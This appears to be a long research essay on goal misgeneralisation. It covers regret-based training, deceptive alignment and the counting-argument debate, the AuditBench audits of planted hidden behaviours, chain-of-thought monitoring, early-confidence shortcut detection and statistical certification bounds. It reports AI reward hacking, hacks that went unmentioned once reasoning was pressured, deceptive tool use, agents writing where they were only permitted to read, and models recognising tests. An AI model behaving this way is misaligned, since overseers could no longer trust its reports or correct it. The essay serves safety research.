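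When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. This was a failure of capability, and it was less harmful. An agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, while the agent that followed the wrong partner ended up with a large negative score.

### When the revealing levels are rare

Placing coins at random helped in CoinRun because the researchers knew which proxy to suspect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies the case where nobody knows the proxy and the levels that would reveal it are rare in training. Suppose an agent pursuing a proxy goal earns 1 in ordinary levels and 0 in the levels that reveal the proxy, which make up a share α of the training set. Its average reward is 1 − α. If α is 1%, the agent scores 0.99, and training may stop there because little reward is left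 to gain.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves a general version of this. If α is no larger than ε, the margin by which training may fall short of the best average reward, then a policy that pursues the proxy goal after training can still count as near-optimal in training. The proof shows that this failure is possible but does not estimate how likely it is.

The paper's alternative is to train against an adversary that chooses levels to maximise the agent's regret:

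regret in a level = best achievable reward in that level − the agent's reward

The agent in the example has a regret of 0 in ordinary levels and 1 in distinguishing ones, so the adversary would keep choosing distinguishing levels until the agent changed. The paper proves that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its reward on any mix of levels from the same space is within ε of the best possible.

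The researchers tested this in three maze games, with distinguishing levels making up between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 of the training levels.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
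| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

In the corner game, every version of regret-based training worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The best version still performed well in all three games when only 1 in 100,000 were. Its adversary could edit levels and had access to the best achievable reward in each one.

Nobody had told the adversary what the proxy was, so these results count against a strict reading of premise 1. But an adversary that could only replay training levels failed when none of them were distinguishing, and one that could edit levels failed when its edits could not create distinguishing levels. The methods that use weak learners to debias classifiers have the same limitation, because they need counterexamples in the training data.

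The method could also fail when the adversary had to estimate the best achievable reward. A practical adversary uses the highest reward the agent has ever earned in a level as its estimate. This was unreliable in the distinguishing levels of the keys game, where chests were scarce and the agent rarely earned a high reward by chance. With this estimate, the adversary that could edit levels did worse than ordinary training.

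### Matching the parts

These experiments suggest how the parts of the two problems correspond.

| Dataset shortcuts | Goals | What they share | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Reward | Training uses both to score outputs | A reward may depend on a long series of actions |
| Cue | Proxy goal | Both fit the training data | A cue affects one answer, while a goal can guide many actions |
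| Challenge set | Behavioural test | Both need cases where the intended rule and the alternative disagree | A model may recognise that it is being tested |
| Weak learner | Weaker overseer | Neither can flag what it cannot detect | An overseer may also supply the rewards |

The last row is the loosest match. An overseer is the person or model that judges a system's behaviour, and the overseer's mistakes can become part of what training rewards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but not more accurate.

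Perfect feedback would not completely solve this. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that even if every training label is correct, a model might learn to give either the correct labels or the labels a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, and they give different labels only when the engineer would be wrong.

### Reasons the comparison may be too pessimistic

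A learned cue need not be a goal, even when researchers describe it as one. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown values. In each example, the model asked the user for the values and then gave the answer. When given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked what 6 was before answering 8. Shah and colleagues describe the unintended goal as asking at least one question before answering. But Gopher may only have copied the format of the examples, much as a classifier learns to use the word "nobody" as a cue. Nothing in the result suggests that Gopher would try to ask questions in other situations.

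The game agents also learned from scratch. The CoinRun agent started with no knowledge of coins, and nothing in its training required it to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want before developers fine-tune it, so the intended objective may be easy for it to represent. Ngo and colleagues mention that InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. It seems to have learned a broader rule than its fine-tuning data required, and in this case that was the rule its developers wanted.

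A model can represent an objective without pursuing it. The bird classifier that Kirichenko and colleagues studied had learned what the birds looked like, but it still relied mostly on the background. Ngo and colleagues argue that a highly capable model might similarly understand what its developers want without adopting it as a goal.

Developers also have more control over training than the researchers who inherited SNLI did. They can generate new situations, test a model partway through training and change its rewards. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes using a family of proxies, each covering one aspect of the intended behaviour, and keeping some out of training as tests. Testing on the held-out proxies is stricter than testing on new examples of a familiar kind, but it still covers only the aspects of behaviour that someone has thought to include.

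Proxy goals may also be predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, some in one stage and others in two stages with different objects. They then gave each agent 276 different pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first. For each agent, they gave every object a score and modelled its choices as

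probability of choosing A over B = σ(score of A − score of B)

Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more common choice in about 90% of the others. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even though they had never had to choose between two goals during training. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. If this worked for larger systems, developers could look for likely proxies before testing.

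Less reassuringly, what an agent learned to value in the first stage often persisted after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change its final preferences. The results may also depend on the setup. Brown and Young's agents usually generalised by shape more than by colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

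### Reasons the comparison may be too optimistic

Unlike a shortcut in a classifier, a wrong goal can become more harmful when the system is skilful in other ways, because the system uses those skills to pursue it. Ngo and colleagues describe a system that uses one component to predict the results of its actions and another to score those results. If the scoring component is wrong, better predictions help the system pursue the wrong goal more effectively, so methods that usually improve generalisation could make the outcome worse.

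An agent can also change the situations it meets, whereas SNLI's sentences stay the same whatever a classifier answers. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, which it could destroy by picking up shields. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields was usually sensible. In tests lasting 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. By destroying the monsters, it had put itself in a situation that training had hardly covered. Training on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, fixed the problem.

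The most important difference may be that a capable model can recognise a test. The word "nobody" has the same effect on a classifier whether or not a researcher is watching. A model that recognises a test could behave as intended during it and pursue a different goal afterwards. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which simulated organisms evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resume it afterwards. They also found that GPT-4 could tell which news articles were too recent to have been in its training data. Recognising recent articles is only one of the abilities a model would need, and it does not show that GPT-4 was hiding anything.

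If a model could recognise tests, this would weaken the evidence from passing them more than an ordinary blind spot does. In the earlier example, one pass raised the probability that a model had the intended objective from 50% to about 56%. If every model with a proxy goal recognised the test and behaved well, the probability would stay at 50%, and more tests that they also recognised would not change it.

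### Would training favour a proxy goal?

Ngo and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, a model is more likely to learn goals that consistently correlate with reward. Besides acquiring resources, such goals might include convincing its supervisors, if their false beliefs sometimes lead them to reward answers, or raising the recorded reward by interfering with how developers measure it. Training on a wider range of tasks would not remove a correlation that comes from the supervisors or the reward process.

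They also describe a harder case, which they call deceptive alignment. Suppose a model has some long-term goal and understands how its training works. Earning high reward could then serve almost any such goal, because it makes developers less likely to change the model and more likely to deploy it. The goal would therefore be correlated with reward in every training situation. Regret-based training could not detect it either, because a model that always behaved well in training would have no regret for the adversary to find. Ngo and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about future systems, not something they have observed.

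Some people use a counting argument to claim that this kind of deception, often called scheming, is likely. A model that behaves well because it shares its developers' aims needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. There are therefore more possible schemers, so training seems more likely to produce one.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. The number of functions that fit those problems perfectly has about 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions give wrong answers to other problems. A counting argument therefore implies that the network should fail on new problems, but the network generalised to the test set.

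Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on new data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained image classifiers to do this. The classifiers were nearly perfect on the training set and close to chance on the test set, while the same kind of network trained normally reached 98.5% on the test set. Belrose and Pope conclude that training does not choose at random among the functions that fit, so we learn little by counting them.

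Belrose and Pope also question whether an AI system has a goal beyond its patterns of behaviour. They give the example of a frog that snaps at flies. If every small black dot it meets is a fly, the frog gets fed whether it is aiming at flies or at dots, so evolution does not favour one aim over the other. Training likewise only has to produce the right behaviour in situations the system is likely to meet. They also think networks are biased against scheming, because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it was no longer in a test. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

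Steven Byrnes replies in a comment on the essay that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing. A simple rule uses only a small part of a program, so the rest can vary freely and many different programs implement the same rule. Counting programs instead of functions therefore favours simple rules and correctly predicts that networks generalise. Byrnes argues that it could still favour misaligned goals, because a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was. He accepts that scheming takes extra computation, which counts against it, but thinks this may matter very little.

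Another commenter uses the CoinRun result to support Belrose and Pope. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent could have learned many strange rules that fit those levels, but it learned to go for the coin.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) defines counting arguments as applying only when there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome, so the dispute depends on what training favours. Belrose and Pope show convincingly that a count alone cannot settle this. But their examples mostly concern whether networks do well on new data, and models that use shortcuts do that too. BERT did well on MNLI's test set while following the word-overlap rules. A network can therefore be strongly biased towards rules that generalise and still learn an unintended one.

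Belrose and Pope's low estimate also applies only to scheming. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin without deceiving anyone, so developers would still have to check for simpler proxy goals even if scheming never arose.

### Does scaling remove the confusion?

A related debate concerns causal confusion, in which a model mistakes a correlation for a cause. Suppose a model predicts whether a bus will be late from whether passengers are carrying umbrellas, without knowing whether it is raining. On days when passengers carry umbrellas, the bus is late 80% of the time if it is raining and 20% of the time if it is dry. The bus is therefore late on 50% of umbrella days in a city where it rains on half of them, and on 74% in a city where it rains on 90% of them. If the model cannot tell the cities apart, adding data from more of them changes the average but never gives a figure that is right for every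 city.

If a model learns to predict late buses from the number of people carrying umbrellas, this shortcut might only make its forecasts less accurate. But if its job were to make the buses punctual, it might try to stop people carrying umbrellas. The same problem could arise with language models, because developers train them to predict text and then use them to take actions.

On the forum LessWrong, alignment researchers have debated whether larger models and datasets will solve this. Pessimists argue that training on fixed data rewards any correlation that improves predictions, and that it is unclear whether fine-tuning can correct the result. Others reply that books and conversations contain much explicit knowledge about causes, which a model has to learn to predict that text well. People also learn most of their science by reading. A model might learn both the correct causal account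 and the misleading correlation, and its behaviour would then depend on which one it used.

Experiments since then give some support to both sides. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found that agents trained only to imitate an expert could learn how to experiment, and then use experiments to discover causal links absent from their training data, as long as they could act on their environment at test time. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate more than 8,300 hours of human video game play and found that larger models and more data improved causal reasoning.

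*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) tested agents in environments with hidden causes. When the distribution of those causes changed, every method that did not adjust for them fell to a success rate near 0%. Methods that did adjust kept much more of their performance, although one of them also failed on the harder tasks. Scaling can help a model make better use of the evidence it has, but it cannot reveal a hidden cause that leaves no trace in the data. Letting the model run experiments might reveal such a cause.

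### Which premises carry over?

Premise 1 applies to goals in the same weak form as it did to NLI. Developers can expose a proxy goal without first naming it, as the regret-based adversary showed. But they need some way to create a situation where the proxy and the intended objective lead to different actions, and to tell that the system could have done better in it.

Premise 2 carries over as a claim about auditors. In the keys game, the same adversary succeeded when it knew the best achievable reward and failed when it had to estimate that reward. *Alignment via Generalization* also argues that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps in a proxy. This does not imply that they are more likely to learn proxy goals in the first place, and the NLI results do not settle the question, since larger models did not consistently rely more on shortcuts. One way to test this would be to train CoinRun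 agents of different sizes, with the coin placed randomly in the same small share of levels, and compare how often each agent misses the coin.

Premise 3 needs its own evidence. In NLI, it concerned a cue that remained inside a model and might still affect its answers. Hiding a proxy goal during testing is a different mechanism, because the model would have to recognise the test and change its behaviour in response. The game agents did not do this, and they failed openly as soon as researchers moved the coin or changed the partner. Researchers can find out whether it happens only by studying models that can recognise a test.

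## Do audits of today's language models find behaviour nobody suspected?

In an alignment audit, a team of people or another AI system searches a trained model for unintended behaviour without knowing in advance what it is. The makers of a challenge set such as HANS start from a shortcut they can already describe, so a successful audit would be a better counterexample to premise 1, the claim that diagnostics found only anticipated shortcuts.

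To measure how well audits work, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*. They describe one of the earlier exercises with human investigators, in which three of four teams found that a model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means earning reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. A team that already knows the answer cannot repeat such an exercise, so AuditBench uses an automated investigator.

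### Fourteen planted behaviours

Each AuditBench model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in many conversations, while others appear only in particular circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally. Another fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests.

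The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had behaved this way. They then trained all the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two methods of discouraging confessions gave 56 models.

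The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. It questioned the target model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged at least one guess correct. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

This scoring is generous because the investigator doesn't have to know which of its guesses is correct. It also has to make ten guesses every time, so the success rate doesn't measure how often it would accuse a harmless model.

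### Which tools helped?

The researchers first gave the investigator only ordinary chat, then added one tool at a time. Three of the tools change how the target model produces text. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's reply, user sampling has the model write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue a plain document outside the chat format. In the "automated" versions of these tools, a second model writes many different prompts and returns all the results to the investigator.

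| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, automated | 58.0% |
| User sampling, automated | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, automated | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, operated by the investigator | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three tools helped only when a second model operated them. In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator had to write its own prompts for text completion, it never used the tool. A tool can produce good evidence without making the investigator more successful, which Sheshadri and colleagues call a "tool-to-agent gap".

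Petri's transcripts show that a tool can even make investigators worse at finding some behaviours. Investigators who read summaries of the transcripts questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. They found one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But they found another, withholding information to protect animals, in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone.

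Other tools examine the model's activations. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when users discussed specific laws, and an investigator who could only chat with the model discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into simpler features, found features related to AI governance and criticism of government. With this clue, the investigator succeeded in 8 runs. Some other tools did better, including automated text completion, with which the investigator succeeded in 15 runs.

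The models' training mattered as much as the tools. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned from descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing, but 22.2% for those that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. On this harder group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

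Automated text completion reached 86.6% on the easiest group, probably because these models had learned their behaviour from documents and the tool has them write documents. That success depends partly on the tool matching the training, and developers cannot count on such a match when a behaviour arises by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their groups best approximates the difficulty of auditing future models.

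Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and its developer can check all ten of an audit's guesses perfectly. If the audit method finds 86.6% of such behaviours and none of the guesses holds up, the probability that the model has none rises to about 88%. If the method finds 22.2%, the probability rises only to about 56%. Both figures assume that a real hidden behaviour is as easy to find as the planted ones.

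### Does AuditBench escape premise 1?

The investigator found behaviours that nobody had described to it, so its successes count against a strict reading of premise 1, much as the hypothesis-only test did. But Sheshadri and colleagues chose all 14 behaviours, so the success rates apply to behaviours that researchers thought of planting, which may also be easier for an investigator to think of. Flattery and invented citations, for example, were well-known faults of language models, and Claude Haiku 4.5's training data probably described them.

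One of its failures suggests that it did favour familiar explanations. A planted behaviour made the model much more peppy as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries directly described this growing enthusiasm, but investigators took it for sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour.

The researchers also used six of the 14 behaviours to develop their tools. They tested different designs on 12 models with these behaviours and checked whether the output gave useful information about the known answer. The model that was sceptical about AI regulation was one of the 12, so the tools' success on it is weaker evidence than success on a behaviour that wasn't used in development. Researchers who tuned weak learners on known shortcuts had the same problem.

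The scoring would count a run as a failure if the investigator found a serious problem that nobody had suspected but missed the planted behaviour. Llama 3.3 has quirks of its own, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that an investigator may report one of those instead.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to detect than natural ones. Each came from brief training on one narrow subject, which tends to change a small, recognisable part of a model's activations. A behaviour that emerged gradually from many kinds of training might leave a less obvious trace.

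### Problems that nobody planted

Reports about production models describe problems that developers did not plant, some of which were found by automated monitoring. *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes how OpenAI had GPT-4o read a more advanced model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, during training. The model often wrote explicit plans to subvert its task, and GPT-4o detected reward hacking in programming tasks much better than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs. OpenAI was already looking for reward hacking, so it had anticipated the general problem, though not necessarily each trick the model used.

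A later discovery came from real conversations. According to *OpenAI Reveals How It Catches Coding Agents Misbehaving in Production*, OpenAI takes de-identified ChatGPT conversations, removes the original reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. Automated monitors then scan the new replies for deception and other misbehaviour. With this method, OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 was using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. OpenAI, as quoted by the forum user Jayjader, attributes this to a bug that had rewarded superficial use of web tools. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, this behaviour made up most of the model's deception.

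This "calculator hacking" is a better counterexample to premise 1 than anything in AuditBench. Nobody had planted the behaviour, and the conversations came from users of an earlier model, GPT-5, so nobody had written them to bring it out. The monitors did depend on a general idea of deception, just as the hypothesis-only test depended on a general idea of where the cues might be.

OpenAI has also used changes in users' mood to decide where to look. It found that conversations in which the user's sentiment worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. AI reviewers then diagnosed what had gone wrong in each conversation. Users seemed unable to notice some of the problems the reviewers reported, but a search that starts from unhappy users will tend to miss problems that leave people satisfied.

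Other problems surfaced without a planned search. Clauday's *OpenAI's goblin postmortem* describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins unusually often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for playful metaphors about creatures, intended for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The habit then spread beyond that personality. It was easy to notice because goblins rarely come up in conversation. A slight preference for one kind of financial advice, spread over as many responses, might have gone unnoticed.

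Outside researchers found another case on an obscure public German wiki, where AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had written 18,000 posts (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*). The agents were supposed to read the web but not write to it, and they were using the wiki to share answers to their task. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident. According to the researchers, the company had found out about it at the time, and the agents' activity dropped sharply a day later, probably because OpenAI had stepped in.

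In another case, OpenAI paused its internal use of a model designed to work for long periods after several incidents. It built new evaluations only after observing these failures, and found that improving the model's results on them also made its behaviour safer in production. Reward hacking was also a surprise at first, but developers now test for it routinely. Anthropic (2025), for example, included evaluations for it in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

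Researchers can also use simulations to look for problems they did not plant. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulated tasks on at least 14 models from six developers to look for serious misbehaviour by agents. As a warning sign, it cites a real incident in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Simulations can uncover new behaviour, but only in situations that researchers choose to simulate. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated, and OpenAI reports that this has already influenced the results of some behavioural tests.

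These cases show that people and automated monitors can find behaviour that nobody had specifically described. But they don't provide a success rate, because nobody knows how many problems went unnoticed. AuditBench does provide one, because its makers know what they planted, but it covers only planted behaviours. To estimate the chance of missing a real problem, a developer has to extrapolate from one kind of evidence or the other.

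### Shortcuts missing from the written reasoning

Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only if the model writes down what it is doing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which the scoring took the model's written reasoning into account. The run was small and not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's description.

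The frequency of hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning, a measure of how often it openly discussed shortcuts, fell by 61%. Over the same period, features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the figures would look like this for every 100 hacks at the start:

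| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this assumption, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. Hacking-related terms fell much more, which suggests that the model also used fewer of them when it did mention a hack. Someone who tracked only those terms would have concluded that hacking was becoming less common.

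Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline.

Google's run is closer to the hidden reliance in premise 3 than the probing results are. Mendelson and Belinkov's probes could detect word overlap in debiased models, but nobody showed that those models still used it to choose their answers. In Google's run, the solutions contained signs of the hack, which is direct evidence that the model was using shortcuts it did not mention. The pressure on the reasoning also resembles training on a challenge set, because it improved the measure it targeted without removing the underlying behaviour.

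These hacks still only partly match premise 3. They were missing from the reasoning but visible in the solutions, so Google could count them and an auditor who checked the solutions would have found them. Premise 3 concerns models whose outputs also look clean. Google's figures leave out any hack that neither the reasoning nor the solution revealed.

### Detecting a decision made too early

In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to detect shortcuts without relying on what the model writes. They reasoned that a model's confidence in its answer should rise gradually if it is working through the problem, while a model using a shortcut may settle on an answer almost immediately and then write reasoning to justify it.

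Their method interrupts the model after each step of its reasoning and makes it start its final answer. It then looks at the probabilities *p*ᵢ that the model gives to every possible next token and computes

confidence = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Confidence here is the negative of the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, so values closer to zero mean greater confidence. With logarithms to base 2, a model that gives four tokens a 25% probability each has a confidence of −2. If it gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each, its confidence is about −0.24. The method plots confidence over the course of the reasoning and measures the area under the curve, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. A model that is confident from the beginning gets a high score, which suggests a shortcut.

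The researchers tested this on three kinds of shortcut, in mathematics problems and in questions about computer code:

- With an explicit hint, the prompt said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a particular value, which was the correct one.
- With an implicit hint, the model had trained on problems that gave the answer away without saying so. In mathematics, for instance, the number of each question was also its answer.
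- With a biased reward, training had also accepted certain wrong answers, such as any number divisible by 5.

They counted a response as a shortcut if it passed only while the hint or loophole was there. For hints, this meant the model's new answer was wrong once they removed the hint. For the biased reward, it meant the same answer failed when they marked it again with a correct checker. Because this tests whether the model relied on the shortcut, the labels are more reliable than those in a study that only checks whether a shortcut was available.

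The table gives the range across three small models with 3 to 4 billion parameters each. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the TruthfulQA audit, so random guessing would score 0.5. The last column is for GPT-4o, which judged the written reasoning.

| Task and shortcut | AUROC of the method | F1 of the method | F1 of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, explicit hint | 0.78–0.83 | 0.73–0.79 | 0.63–0.66 |
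| Mathematics, implicit hint | 0.86–0.94 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.59–0.62 |
| Mathematics, biased reward | 0.90–0.95 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.60–0.62 |
| Code, explicit hint | 0.64–0.71 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Code, implicit hint | 0.69–0.77 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.22–0.38 |
| Code, biased reward | 0.70–0.77 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.38–0.52 |

The method did better than GPT-4o in every setting, but it was much less accurate on code than on mathematics. Zhang and colleagues think this is because answers about code are longer, which makes it harder to estimate how far the model has settled on an answer. An older method, which samples eight answers after each step and checks how often they pass, was about as accurate on mathematics but took roughly 15 times as long.

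The method doesn't need a description of the shortcut, which helps against premise 1. But it assumes that the shortcut makes the model decide early. This was likely in all three settings, because the hint or the rule for getting an easy reward was available before the reasoning began. A shortcut that arose halfway through a long task might not produce the same pattern. An honest model could also be confident early because it found a problem easy, though the mathematics tests largely avoided this by using only hard problems.

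Zhang and colleagues also chose the score above which a response counts as a shortcut by finding the value with the best F1 on labelled examples. A developer looking for an unknown shortcut would have no such examples. The AUROC figures do not depend on this choice, so they are a better guide to how the method might do on a new shortcut of a similar kind.

Zhang and colleagues then used the method to warn reward models, which score responses during training. Without a warning, two leading reward models often accepted responses that had reached the right answer through a hint. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the reasoning probably did not match the model's real decision process, the reward models favoured honest responses more. But the researchers tested this only on responses that models had already written. Training a model with these warnings would put pressure on the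 signal that the detector relies on, as Google's run did with written reasoning, so early confidence might become a less reliable sign of a shortcut.

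## What evidence could certify that a model learned the intended objective?

Audits and monitors find some problems, but to certify a model, a developer must make a claim about the problems nobody found. Stronger claims require more assumptions. The table lists four kinds of certificate, from weakest to strongest.

| Certificate | What the developer can claim | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| List of passed tests | The model passed these tests. | The scoring was correct. |
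| Bounded failure rate | The model fails on at most a stated share of inputs from a stated distribution. | The test inputs were independent draws from that distribution. |
| Bound over a family of requirements | The model violates few requirements, including ones it never trained on. | The tested requirements were independent draws from a distribution that represents what the developers want. |
| Claim about the objective | The model pursues the intended objective, including in situations absent from training. | The evidence excludes every other objective that would produce the same results. |

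A challenge set such as HANS offers only the weakest kind of evidence that a model learned the intended objective. Passing it shows that the model did well on 30,000 sentence pairs. That result predicts performance on other sentences only if someone can explain how the tested pairs relate to the sentences the model will encounter.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose a model fails on an unknown share *p* of inputs, and a tester draws *n* of those inputs independently. The chance that the model passes every trial is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the model does pass them all, the tester can rule out any value of *p* that would have made this result very unlikely, say less than 5%. The borderline value satisfies

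(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. This means that a model with a higher failure rate would pass all 3,000 trials less than 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that this particular model is safe, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

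A bound of 0.1% may not be enough, because a service that handles a billion requests a day could stay within it and still fail a million times a day. To bound the rate at one in a million, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

The bound also depends on how the developer runs the test. If the checker notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 0.2%. If the model fails once, the bound rises to about 0.16%. A developer who then fixes that failure and reruns the same 3,000 inputs cannot claim 0.1% again, because those inputs have helped shape the model. An updated model needs its own test, as does a copy trained with a different random seed. According to *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a survey of research from a workshop on trustworthy language models, Bakman and colleagues proved that testing a fixed model from the outside cannot guarantee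 its alignment after an update.

The derivation says nothing about inputs from outside the sampled distribution. If a share *q* of the inputs in real use come from outside it, the most the tester can say is

failure rate in use ≤ (1 − *q*) × 0.1% + *q* × 100%

With *q* at 5%, the bound is about 5.1%, and more trials from the original distribution could not bring it below 5%. The problem is worse if a model can recognise tests, because all of its behaviour in real use may then lie outside what the tester sampled.

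Held-out test sets like SNLI's came fairly close to meeting the sampling assumption. A score of 90% was a reasonable estimate of accuracy on other sentences that crowd workers might write under the same instructions, but people mistook it for an estimate of how well the model could draw inferences.

### Sampling requirements as well as examples

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua propose testing a model on new requirements as well as new examples. They call their framework Aligned-PAC learning, after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of how well a rule learned from a sample will do on new examples.

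A requirement, which the paper calls a "proxy", has three parts: a loss function that scores each output, a distribution of examples, and a threshold τ, the highest acceptable average loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit how far the car departs from human driving on ordinary roads, and another might limit collisions in hazardous situations. Separate thresholds prevent slightly better imitation on wide, empty roads from making up for hitting rare hazards, which could happen if developers averaged everything into a single score.

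The tester samples at two levels, first drawing a requirement from a distribution over requirements and then drawing examples for it. If losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1 and *u* is the model's average loss on a requirement, then

violation = (*u* − τ)² if *u* is above τ, and 0 otherwise

If a model's loss on a requirement is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.1, its violation is 0.09. The "mis-alignment gap" is the average violation over the whole distribution of requirements minus the average over the requirements used in training. A large gap means that the training results overstate how well the model meets the requirements as a whole.

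The paper's first theorem says how much testing is enough to estimate this gap to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

fresh requirements: *N* = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε², rounded up

examples per requirement: *k* = 1/ε, rounded up

For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, *N* = 8 × ln(4/0.05) / 0.01 ≈ 3,505.6, which rounds up to 3,506. Each requirement needs 10 examples. The tester also picks randomly from the training requirements 3,506 times, with 10 new examples each time, so the total is 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples.

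These numbers come from adding two sources of error. Sampling only 3,506 requirements can put each average off by about 0.025. Using only 10 examples per requirement can add an error of up to another 0.025, because noise makes violations look larger on average. For instance, a model exactly at the threshold has no violation, but its measured loss will sometimes be above the threshold by chance. Each average is therefore within 0.05 of the truth, and the difference between them is within 0.1 of its true value.

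An error of 0.1 is quite large on this scale. Suppose a model has no violations on its training requirements and the estimated gap is zero. The true average violation could still be 0.09, as it would be if the model's loss were 0.3 above the threshold on every requirement. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a more efficient method, in which the number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³. They prove that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

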